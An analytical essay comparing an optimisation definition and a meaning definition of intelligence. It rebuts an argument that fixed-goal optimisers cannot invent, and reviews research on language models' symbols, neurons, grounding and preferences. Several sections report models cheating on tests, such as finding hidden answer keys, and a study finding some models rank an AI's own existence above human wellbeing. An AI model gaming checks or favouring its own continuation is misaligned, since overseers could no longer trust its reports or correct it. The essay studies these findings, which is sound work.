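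A paperclip maker does give up more resources to the paperclips themselves, since steel bent into clips can't go into new factories or computers. But a patient machine would put off making most of the clips until it had no serious rivals left. The essay's answer is that even a machine with no rivals would have to guard against new ones, including any copies of itself that had changed. This would keep up the pressure to be intelligent, but not obviously the pressure to want intelligence for its own sake, since a machine whose goal is paperclips would already have good reason to stay intelligent in order to defend them.

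The evidence from humans is also mixed. Scientists and rocket engineers pursue goals far removed from those natural selection favoured, but most still want food, company and their colleagues' good opinion. Intelligence seems to have added new goals to the old ones more often than it replaced them.

The argument gives little support to the meaning definition in any case. Selection would favour machines that sought power whether or not they had thought about what their goals meant, just as it favours bacteria that resist antibiotics. Villarreal expected understanding to bring a machine's goals closer to the culture around it, whereas selection would favour whatever goals helped a machine outgrow its competitors. The essay does not claim that people would be safe from the machine that won.

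## Whether a system with fixed goals can invent anything new

Villarreal also argues that a machine with a simple final goal would fall short of general intelligence even if it could keep that goal however much it learned, because it could never aim at anything that doesn't exist yet. Scientists look for theories nobody has thought of, and engineers for machines nobody has built. If a system with fixed goals can't do this, a paperclip maker could use the knowledge it started with but never add much to it.

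Villarreal set out the argument in June 2024, in *the impossibility of a rational intelligence optimizer*, and extended it that October. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A coherent optimiser, meaning one whose preferences fit a utility function, has to rank states of the world.
2. To rank them by an abstract aim, such as kindness, it needs something it can check in each state, which usually means a measurement.
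3. The measurement stands directly for something in the world, so the optimiser now pursues a first-order sign instead of the abstract aim.
4. Something that doesn't exist yet can't have a first-order sign, because there is nothing for the sign to stand for.
5. A coherent optimiser therefore can't aim at anything new.

### Sign function collapse

The third step is a case of sign function collapse, in which a higher-order sign turns into a first-order one. This is harmless when "apple juice" becomes just the name of a drink, but Villarreal thinks it does damage when the sign is a goal.

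In the earlier example of the thermostat with the metal strip, "strip bent, air conditioner on" normally indicates a hot room. Suppose an agent has this state as its goal. If it only measures whether the strip is bent and the air conditioner is running, it can screw the strip down so that it stays bent and attach it to an air conditioner that is already on. This fully meets the goal as measured, but the strip no longer indicates the temperature. An agent that kept the original meaning would put a heater near the thermostat, so that the heat would bend the strip and the strip would switch on the air conditioner.

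Villarreal applies the same idea to human life, which people value because it stands for many other things they care about, such as empathy and intimacy. Someone who valued human life as a first-order sign would care about a global population counter.

The obvious objection is that a utility function can include the connections that Villarreal says it must lose. Here are two possible goals for the agent with the thermostat:

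| What the agent does | Goal A: strip bent and air conditioner on | Goal B: heat bends the strip, and the strip starts the air conditioner |
|---|---|---|
| Screws the strip down | Achieved | Not achieved |
| Puts a heater near the thermostat | Achieved | Achieved |
| Leaves a cool room alone | Not achieved | Not achieved |

A utility function that assigns 1 to success at goal B and 0 to failure is just as coherent as one that does so for goal A. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not restrict what an outcome may include, so it can include causes. An optimiser with goal B would use the heater, which is the behaviour Villarreal thought a coherent optimiser couldn't guarantee.

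Villarreal could reply that the agent still has to check that the room is hot, and that it could tamper with any thermometer it used. But an agent that plans with a model of the world can have a goal about a hidden variable, one of the inferred quantities in Wentworth's pointers problem. Here that variable is the room's temperature, and the thermometer reading is only evidence of it. If the agent considers holding a match to the thermometer, its model predicts a high reading in a cool room, so the plan doesn't meet the goal. The agent may be wrong about the temperature, as a person may be.

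Villarreal later accepted that measurement isn't essential, because an agent could also pick out "strip bent, air conditioner on" from a diagram of the thermostat. The argument still fails, since a diagram can show what causes what.

Villarreal also holds that ranking itself causes the collapse. Someone who chooses pizzas by topping and price has to merge two lists into a single list of combinations, which Villarreal counts as one first-order code. But the merged list loses nothing. Three toppings and four prices give 12 entries, each of which still includes a topping and a price.

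### Goodhart's law

Villarreal attributes Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to sign function collapse. If a government pays schools by their exam results, for instance, teachers will drill pupils on past papers, and the results will become a worse guide to what the pupils have learned. In Villarreal's terms, "a good education" depends on many other signs, and the exam result has replaced them all.

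This describes the school well, but Goodhart's law also applies to concrete goals. Suppose a farmer wants the heaviest of 1,000 potatoes and weighs each one on a scale that is often wrong by 50 grams. The scale will probably have overstated the weight of the potato with the highest reading. If the farmer weighs 100,000 potatoes instead, the highest reading will probably be even further off. The problem comes from choosing the highest score on an imperfect measure, and it affects abstract aims more often because they are harder to measure.

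AI companies face the same problem when they train models by rewarding results that can be checked automatically. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* explains that such training can lead models to exploit loopholes, for example by finding a hidden answer key. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in tests by the startup Gray Swan, the rate of this behaviour was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such a difference is hard to explain if pursuing a measurable goal always destroys the aim behind it. Villarreal could say, perhaps correctly, that the better-behaved models aren't coherent optimisers, but then the argument doesn't apply to some of the most capable systems companies have built.

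### Galatea and the clockwork toy

In the Greek myth, the sculptor Pygmalion falls in love with a statue he has made, and a goddess brings it to life. In Villarreal's version, Pygmalion is an inventor who builds a clockwork woman and programs her with responses to an almost unlimited number of situations. He gets tired of winding her up and prays for help. The goddess makes a living copy, Galatea, who knows about the same situations but can also take higher-order signs as goals.

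Galatea gets in the way of the toy's goals, so the toy tries to remove her. It already has a plan for every situation it knows about. Galatea can win only by inventing a way to control the toy or its surroundings that neither of them knows yet. She can aim for it because she can describe it by what it has to do, much as "a theory of quantum gravity" describes a gap in physics rather than a particular theory. According to Villarreal, the toy could not do the same in her position, because its goals are specific outcomes in the world as it already understands it.

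The toy loses because Villarreal has given it no way to search. Its inventor wrote its plans in advance, so it is more like Block's table of conversations than an optimiser. If we kept its goals the same but added a program that generates designs and predicts what each one would do, the toy might find a trap that nobody had programmed into it. If we took away Galatea's ability to try out ideas, her abstract goal would not help her.

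Villarreal thinks the toy could be dangerous, because a "windup bomb" with enough built-in knowledge of physics and people might achieve its goal before anyone could invent a defence.

### Searching for something nobody can name

A program can search for something without having a name for it, as long as it can recognise it. Suppose the program's goal is to find a whole number between 2 and 8,050 that divides 8,051 exactly. It tries each number in turn and stops at 83, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Until then it has only a description of the answer and a way to check candidates.

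Villarreal anticipates examples like this and treats them as a special case, because the answer to a sum is already a known sign that the description can collapse into. A description of a real novelty has no known sign to collapse into. Villarreal adds that we can't know in advance whether a search for a novelty will succeed, because of the halting problem, Turing's discovery that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

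But all of this is also true of searching for a mathematical proof. A proof checker is a program that accepts a text only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. We can choose a statement and define a utility function that assigns 1 to any outcome in which someone has written a proof of it that the checker accepts, and 0 to every other outcome. Nobody can name the proof beforehand or be sure that it exists.

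This creates a dilemma for Villarreal. If "a proof of this statement" is a higher-order sign, a coherent optimiser can have a higher-order sign as its goal. If it is a first-order sign because a program can check it, first-order goals are enough for finding new things.

### What makes a system open-ended

Villarreal cites researchers at Google DeepMind as allies, because they also think that a superhuman AI would have to keep discovering new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds the series of things it produces both novel and learnable. The observer has seen the first t products and uses them to predict a later one, number T. If error(t, T) is the average error of that prediction, the two conditions are:

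- **Novel:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later product T′ that is harder to predict from the same evidence, so error(t, T′) > error(t, T).
- **Learnable:** seeing more products makes a given later one easier to predict. If t′ is between t and T, then error(t′, T) < error(t, T).

An engineering student who has studied a machine's first 10 aircraft designs might predict the 11th with an error of 2 and the 50th with an error of 9. After she has studied 49 designs, her error for the 50th might fall to 3. The machine is open-ended for her because its designs keep surprising her and she can learn from them. It wouldn't be open-ended for a mouse, which couldn't learn from the designs, or for an alien who knew everything about flight and so wouldn't be surprised. A television showing random static isn't open-ended, because a viewer soon learns all there is to know about it. A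 television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next.

The definition doesn't mention the system's goals, and the paper's leading example is AlphaGo, whose only goal was to win at Go. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts, and people who studied its play got better at the game. The paper that Villarreal cites therefore counts a system with a fixed goal as open-ended.

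AlphaGo invented strategies for only one game, and Hughes and colleagues stress that this kind of training can't by itself produce discoveries that combine distant fields. The number of new strategies is also finite, because a Go board has only so many possible positions. The researchers therefore allow that a system can be open-ended for a limited time. For AdA, an agent that learned a huge variety of tasks in a simulated world, the limit was about a month of training.

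POET, another of their examples, gives Villarreal some support. It creates a series of terrains, trains an agent on each, and sometimes moves agents between terrains. Some agents eventually master terrains that no agent could have learned by training on them directly. Pursuing a goal directly can therefore work less well than first learning skills that seem unrelated to it. But POET is itself a program with fixed rules for choosing terrains, and an optimiser that understood the benefits of learning such skills first could do so as a means to its goal.

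Hughes and colleagues did not consider the language models of 2024 open-ended. Developers had trained them on fixed collections of data, so an observer who had learned everything in the data would eventually stop being surprised by the models' output. The researchers thought that a model might still combine ideas in new ways without limit if something outside it could check the results.

### Two proofs from 2026

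Mathematics has such a check, and in 2026 AI systems used it to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the most famous problems in mathematics was whether a smooth flow could break down. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force.

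OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), they found the proof on 18 October and translated it into the proof-checking language Lean the next day. The result also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

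In each case the agents worked towards a target fixed in advance and produced something that nobody could have named beforehand. This is strong evidence that working towards a fixed target doesn't rule out invention.

How much the agents invented in the Navier–Stokes case is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with a very valuable hint. The local smoothing proof supports the same conclusion whoever is right.

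Villarreal could also answer that these agents learned from human writing and may have absorbed our abstract aims along with our mathematics. The proofs can't rule this out, because they show only that the agents' task was fixed, not that the agents had a single final goal. But a system can also develop new concepts as a means to a fixed end. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model playing unfamiliar games wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to help it play.

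A proof checker can accept a proof that no human understands, and such a proof would be novel but not learnable. Twenty-five Fields medallists similarly complain in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

### Who chose the questions

A better reply is that people chose both problems. Finding something worth proving doesn't come with a checker the way proving a given conjecture does. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* distinguishes strategic taste, which is deciding what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is deciding how to solve it. If AI systems had only tactical taste, people would still supply the part of invention that Villarreal considers most important.

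AI systems already do very well at the tactical kind. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent carried out the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach counted as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

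Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model judge the originality of 540 of the models' final submissions. Some adjusted a known recipe, others combined known components, and a few modified a component. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, 72 per cent of which combined known components. A few days of work on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, so this doesn't show a special weakness in machines.

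In their most relevant experiment, they gave two models, Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5, altered versions of four problems that roughly described the goal but left out the scoring rule. A system that could pursue only a measure it was given would have been stuck. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. The models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more, from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert level for the stronger model, though with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. Both models could therefore turn a description into a measure, but they probably worked better when they were given one.

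*TasteVal* does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better and comparing their answers with the judgements of experienced researchers. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. Guessing would get 46 pairs right on average and would often be off by about 5, so Fable 5's total of about 55 is not far above guesswork.

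Newer models have not done better. When Sarah Wang repeated the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The test is small, so a score slightly under half could be bad luck, but the rerun gives no evidence that this kind of judgement is improving along with mathematical ability.

One of the models' mistakes looks rather like sign function collapse. When two proposals answered the same research question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it and too little to whether it was good research. Fable 5 did better on pairs that answered different questions, at 69 per cent. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader worried that Anthropic could now train its models to do well on the test. One of the test's creators replied that it was unclear how far improvement on one such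 test would carry over to others, which is the usual worry about turning a measure into a target.

Human researchers don't have a reliable measure of good research either. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals. The 77 per cent figure applies to pairs of proposals that they had discussed, felt confident about and given clearly different scores.

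Another study suggests that AI agents may be better at choosing a question than at working out how to study it. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature of four research fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another. They were much more likely to share a paper's problem and motivation than its concrete approach or research plan.

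Most of the models in that study were small and cheap. Resemblance to published papers is also an odd test of invention, because a really original idea would not resemble any of them. Zhong and colleagues checked this by asking experts to rate proposals without telling them where the proposals came from. The AI proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings, which suggests that most were poor ideas rather than overlooked discoveries.

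### What survives of the argument

Villarreal is right that research depends on aims such as "interesting" and "important", which nobody knows how to check automatically and whose meaning changes as a field develops. A system that replaced such an aim with a fixed score would eventually pursue the score at the expense of the research. The results on choosing proposals suggest that current models are not yet good at judging ideas without an automatic checker.

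But these results concern the models' skill and don't show that fixed goals hold them back. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a reason to look for new physics, since better physics might lead to more paperclips. It could start with a rough idea of which research is promising and revise that idea whenever a project it had favoured failed. Its final goal would stay the same while its idea of what was worth investigating changed, just as an investor who only wants money can learn to recognise good inventions.

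Such a machine might still miss discoveries that a curious person would make. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages, and a machine that studied only what had an obvious use would have stopped long before then. A more far-sighted machine would notice this pattern and set aside some resources for research with no obvious use, as many governments do.

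## What present AI models show about meaning and goals

Researchers can test the behaviour of language models and examine the numbers inside them, which they cannot do with imaginary paperclip makers and clockwork toys. Engineers build a language model in two main stages. First they train a neural network to predict text. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* explains that the text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers, and that these pass through many layers of artificial neurons until the last layer produces the next token. In the second stage, the engineers reward the model for good answers, as judged by people or a checking program.

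Each of these stages could support one of the two definitions. Predicting text looks like learning what words mean from their relations to other words, although a network may learn only which words tend to occur together. Training by reward looks like acquiring goals, but a network may pick up habits that earned rewards without having any goal.

### Symbols for roles

Suppose a model reads "lamp river lamp", then "cheese seven cheese", then "cloud boot", and has to continue. The answer is "cloud", because each group follows the pattern ABA. If the groups had followed ABB, the answer would be "boot". In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave 2,000 such problems to Llama3-70B, an open language model, and it solved 95 per cent of them. They chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on anything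 it had read about lamps or clouds. Psychologists had earlier used such tasks to argue that human infants process symbols.

Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three sets of attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words within a group and mark each one by its role, A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use these marks to work out which role comes next.
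- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that has this role in the last group.

To check this, the researchers ran the model on pairs of problems in which the same word had different roles, and copied the activity of particular heads from one run into the other. The model's answer shifted towards the word that the copied role required. When they switched off the most important heads one after another, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all of them were off.

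A mark for "A" is a higher-order sign because it depends on how other signs are related. Nobody designed it, so it is good evidence for Villarreal's view that a capable system builds signs about signs. The marks are not perfectly abstract, since they retain some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that human symbols may not be perfectly abstract either, because people also reason better about some subjects than others.

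Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied when such signs appear. They trained small networks from scratch on similar problems, then swapped the internal signs for A and B and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. This "flip rate" was near zero after training on 200 examples and reached 100 per cent with 100,000. With a vocabulary of only 100 words, it was 5 per cent when the networks learned two rules and 95 per cent when they learned ten. Varied training data mattered far more than the network's design, and even a plain network with no attention heads developed the signs.

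Some networks did well without symbols. In one version of the training data, each word always had the same role, so "lamp", for example, was always an A. The networks solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, with a flip rate near zero, presumably because they had memorised which words were As. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed, but those with a larger vocabulary still succeeded.

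A high score on familiar problems therefore doesn't show that a network uses symbols, which supports the complaint that a system can perform well without understanding. But a more varied test revealed the difference, and the optimisation definition requires good performance in varied situations. The experiments also suggest that networks form symbols when simpler ways of predicting the answer stop working. This fits Legg and Hutter's view of understanding as a means to success. But the small networks are only a partial model of Llama3-70B, because they developed only the first of its three sets of heads and applied the rule differently.

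### Neurons as small signs

Villarreal finds signs in a thermostat's metal strip, so a single artificial neuron, which responds strongly to some inputs and weakly to others, should count as a small sign too. For years the evidence seemed to be against this. One neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Such a neuron would be a poor sign of any one of those concepts, because its response wouldn't show which one was present.

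Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread this evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the cat-and-car neuron responds to pointed, V-shaped contours, including those of flames and foxes' faces. Cammarata thinks a neuron usually starts with one concept and picks up related ones during training. For example, one neuron in a language model responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

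thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. The change is also large for an older model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of its 307,200 neurons, but Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. The model is the same, so the improvement must come from better tools or a more generous standard. Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose.

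Other findings are consistent with this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that single neurons give about as compact a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders, extra networks that researchers built because they thought neurons mixed too many concepts to be useful. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

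If these findings hold, the meaning definition becomes somewhat more exact, because researchers counting a model's levels of signs have a plausible unit to start with. They would still have to show what the rest of the network does with each neuron, and the label they choose for a neuron, such as "pointed", may leave something out. The *Hindustan Times* illustrates Nanda's worry with a neuron for pointed objects that might also help to represent a plan for world domination whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks.

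### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The roles A and B don't stand for anything outside the text. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had something real to represent, the motion of planets. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

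Johannes Kepler could also predict where planets would be, because he knew that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the sun's and planet's masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little more to predict the force, then searched for the formula that best matched its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were wrong, and three left out distance altogether. The same search found the right law every time when they applied it to a simple predictor that had the true masses, speeds and positions.

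They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal moves. But when trained further to reconstruct the whole board, the networks often got squares wrong in ways that left the same moves legal. They seem to have kept only as much of the board as they needed for the next move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure with planets to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with small errors. They then looked for the ellipse and the force in the network's internal activity, again on a scale where 1 is perfect:

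| Past positions the network could use | Fit for the ellipse | Fit for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Two positions suit Newton's method because they give the planet's speed and direction, and the force then determines how its path bends. Two positions are too few to define an ellipse, but with 100, a network can fit one and continue the curve. Fitting the ellipse gave better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise.

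Prediction can thus produce concepts that go well beyond the data, but the network forms the ones that help with its task. Liu and colleagues argue that accurate prediction isn't enough for scientific understanding, because only a law such as Newton's would carry over to cases unlike those in the data. Their argument counts against measuring understanding by a score on one set of questions, but not against the optimisation definition as a whole, because Yudkowsky requires breadth and a system that can predict orbits but not forces is narrow.

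These were also specialised networks that had not been trained on physics texts. Vafa and colleagues did test three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving each a few of the forces along an orbit and asking it to fill in the others. The answers were mostly poor. However, the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to guess that before they could use any physics they had learned.

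### Whether text alone can give words a meaning

Someone who knows no Hungarian and has only a dictionary written in Hungarian can look up any word, but will find only more Hungarian. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text has much the same problem, because nobody can derive real-world meaning from text alone. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* calls this the most commonly accepted view.

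Storing words as long lists of numbers, as neural networks do, doesn't solve the problem, since the lists could be just as cut off from the world. Mollo and Millière accept this in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) but think some models trained only on text can refer to things anyway. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they hold that reference depends on a causal history connecting an internal state with the thing it is about. The word "Danube", for example, appears in a model's training text because people saw the river and wrote about it. Training on people's ratings can strengthen the connection, since people will mark down an answer that puts the Danube in Spain. Mollo and Millière leave open whether such a model understands anything.

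This is a plausible answer to the argument from the dictionary. Most people have never been to Antarctica, and their word for it refers to the place only because of what others have seen and reported. But a causal link alone can't be enough for reference, because a photocopier's printout of "Danube" also traces back to the river. The ratings seem to give the model a standard by which its state can be wrong, which the photocopier lacks. A fuel gauge gets such a standard from the person who installs it.

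In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that models connect words with their surroundings mainly in the middle layers, where attention heads gather information about the surroundings and use it to predict the word. They found this effect in two current types of network but not in unidirectional LSTMs, an older type. If a model receives its surroundings only as text, Bender and Koller could still reply that it has connected one piece of text with another. That objection would be harder to make about a model that receives pictures.

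All of this concerns semantic meaning. Evidence of foundational meaning has to come from a model's goals.

### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) looked for goals in 23 language models by having them choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first.

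They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Because a model's answers vary, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the utility fluctuates:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the two averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

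No utilities can fit preferences that run in a circle, like those of the person who kept exchanging fruit. A model that answered at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent, and more capable models generally produced fewer circles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have developed value systems, including some disturbing ones that rank an AI's own existence above human wellbeing.

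A system can rank options consistently without having goals. A football almanac, for example, ranks every club consistently but has no goal of making any of them win. A model trained on a great deal of human opinion could likewise give consistent answers about which outcome is better without trying to bring it about.

Models' answers may also depend on how researchers ask. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models' answers to questionnaires about values changed with the language, question order and answer format. Researchers adopted forced choices partly to avoid this, but *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results from this method can still be noisy and need checks for stability.

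Asking models to value things in money is a stricter test. If a model says a person would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, it should also say they would pay £10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function could reproduce models' answers faithfully. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, though, so the result is better evidence about their skill at estimating than about any goals of their own.

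### Preferences that don't motivate

If a preference is a goal, it should affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured the preferences of seven models by the same method. The rankings were very consistent and predicted 94.4 per cent of choices the researchers had held back. They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In half the cases the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other half from the bottom third.

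A panel of AI judges compared the entries without seeing the promises. Excluding ties, entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the models were already doing their best or were ignoring everything in the prompt except the task. When they urged a model to make a strong effort, its entry beat the ordinary one 76.8 per cent of the time, so there was room for improvement. Entries written for a sponsor who would fund something harmful beat entries written with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time, so the models did respond to what was at stake.

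This is strong evidence that the rankings in *Utility Engineering* are not goals in the ordinary sense, at least for writing tasks in models like these. It doesn't show that the models have no goals. They wrote worse for harmful causes, which looks like the effect of training against causing harm, and equally well for all other causes, as one would expect from models trained to help whoever is asking. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did affect their advice about donations.

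### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

To compare models, researchers need a measure of goal-directedness that doesn't just reward ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. For example, a model estimating the height of a block with an unreliable ruler can do better by averaging several measurements. If it is able to take an average but measures only once, a poor estimate shows a lack of goal-directedness rather than a lack of ability. The researchers test each ability separately, use the results to work out how well the model could do on the whole task, and compare this with how well it does. By this standard, Zhou and Ackerman's models were not fully goal-directed, because they wrote better when someone urged them to.

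*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure of goal-directedness for simple simulated worlds. The measure is based on whether a system's behaviour would be nearly the best possible for many different reward functions, each of which gives rewards in only a few situations. For example, a walker who heads straight for one corner does nearly as well as possible if the reward is there, but one who wanders about would do poorly almost wherever the reward was.

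Both measures judge goals by behaviour, so they are compatible with the view that goals depend partly on the observer. Two other projects also look inside the model. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studies models that are writing programs in several steps, and looks for an internal state that represents the next sub-goal separately from the code that will carry it out. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes an agent's surroundings to see whether it still pursues its goal, and examines its internal states. Finding such a state would be a better reason to say that a model has a goal than the convenience of the description. It still wouldn't make the goal a final one, because the model may hold it only until the task is over.

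### Cheating on a task

Gray Swan's cheating rates help show whether a model that understands what a task means also pursues it. The rates range from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7.

A high rate of cheating doesn't prove that a model understood the task and pursued something else, because the model might have thought the task was to pass the check. Mazeika, who also worked on CheatBench, another test of cheating, suggests in an IT Brew interview that this isn't the whole explanation. He says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the behaviour effectively. If a model stops cheating when a user says this, it can evidently distinguish cheating from doing the work, even though it didn't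 act on that distinction without the instruction.

This resembles a mild, correctable version of the genie who knows what we want but doesn't care. It is evidence that understanding a task is not enough to make a system pursue it. The low rates show that builders can get systems to pursue the tasks they understand, as Loosemore's supporters expected, but this appears to take suitable training as well as understanding. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's lighter line of models, so differences in ability may explain part of the gap.

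Even the models that cheat most seem to have a mixture of habits that different situations bring out, rather than a high score as their final goal. In a test with four scenarios, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking Like Behavior in LLMs* found that cheating depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A machine whose only goal was a high score would cheat whenever it expected to get away with it, whatever the wording. Rates also vary between tests: Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of cases in Gray Swan's tests and 11 per cent in CheatBench, where Grok reached 78 per cent.

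Even at the best rate, an agent does not pursue its task reliably. An agent with a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating at each opportunity has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 separate opportunities. Agents meet such opportunities many times a day, according to Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

### Results that would count against each definition

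An experiment can't prove a definition false, but it can make one less fruitful, in Carnap's sense, by showing that what the definition describes explains little. Some of the findings favour neither definition. Neurons with a single main meaning fit both, because a system needs internal signs both to pursue goals well and to give meaning. Consistent answers about preferences are also neutral, at least until someone shows that they affect behaviour.

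A system that did well in many unfamiliar domains without forming anything like symbols would count against the meaning definition, but none of these studies found one. Models that understand a task and cheat anyway count only against the further claim that understanding shapes a system's goals. Villarreal could accept that these models are intelligent and say they learned the wrong connection between signs, as the maze agent did with yellow and cheese.

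A system that was extremely capable in many fields but had no lasting goals would be awkward for the optimisation definition. Zhou and Ackerman's models partly fit this description, since they write competently in several genres and their apparent preferences make no difference to how well they do it. A supporter of the definition can answer that the prompt supplies the goal, and that intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goal a system has at the time. This is reasonable, but it changes how one would measure a model's intelligence. Yudkowsky counts bits using the system's own ranking of outcomes, whereas someone testing a language model has to use the user's ranking.

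## How each definition changes what counts as AGI and how to make it safe

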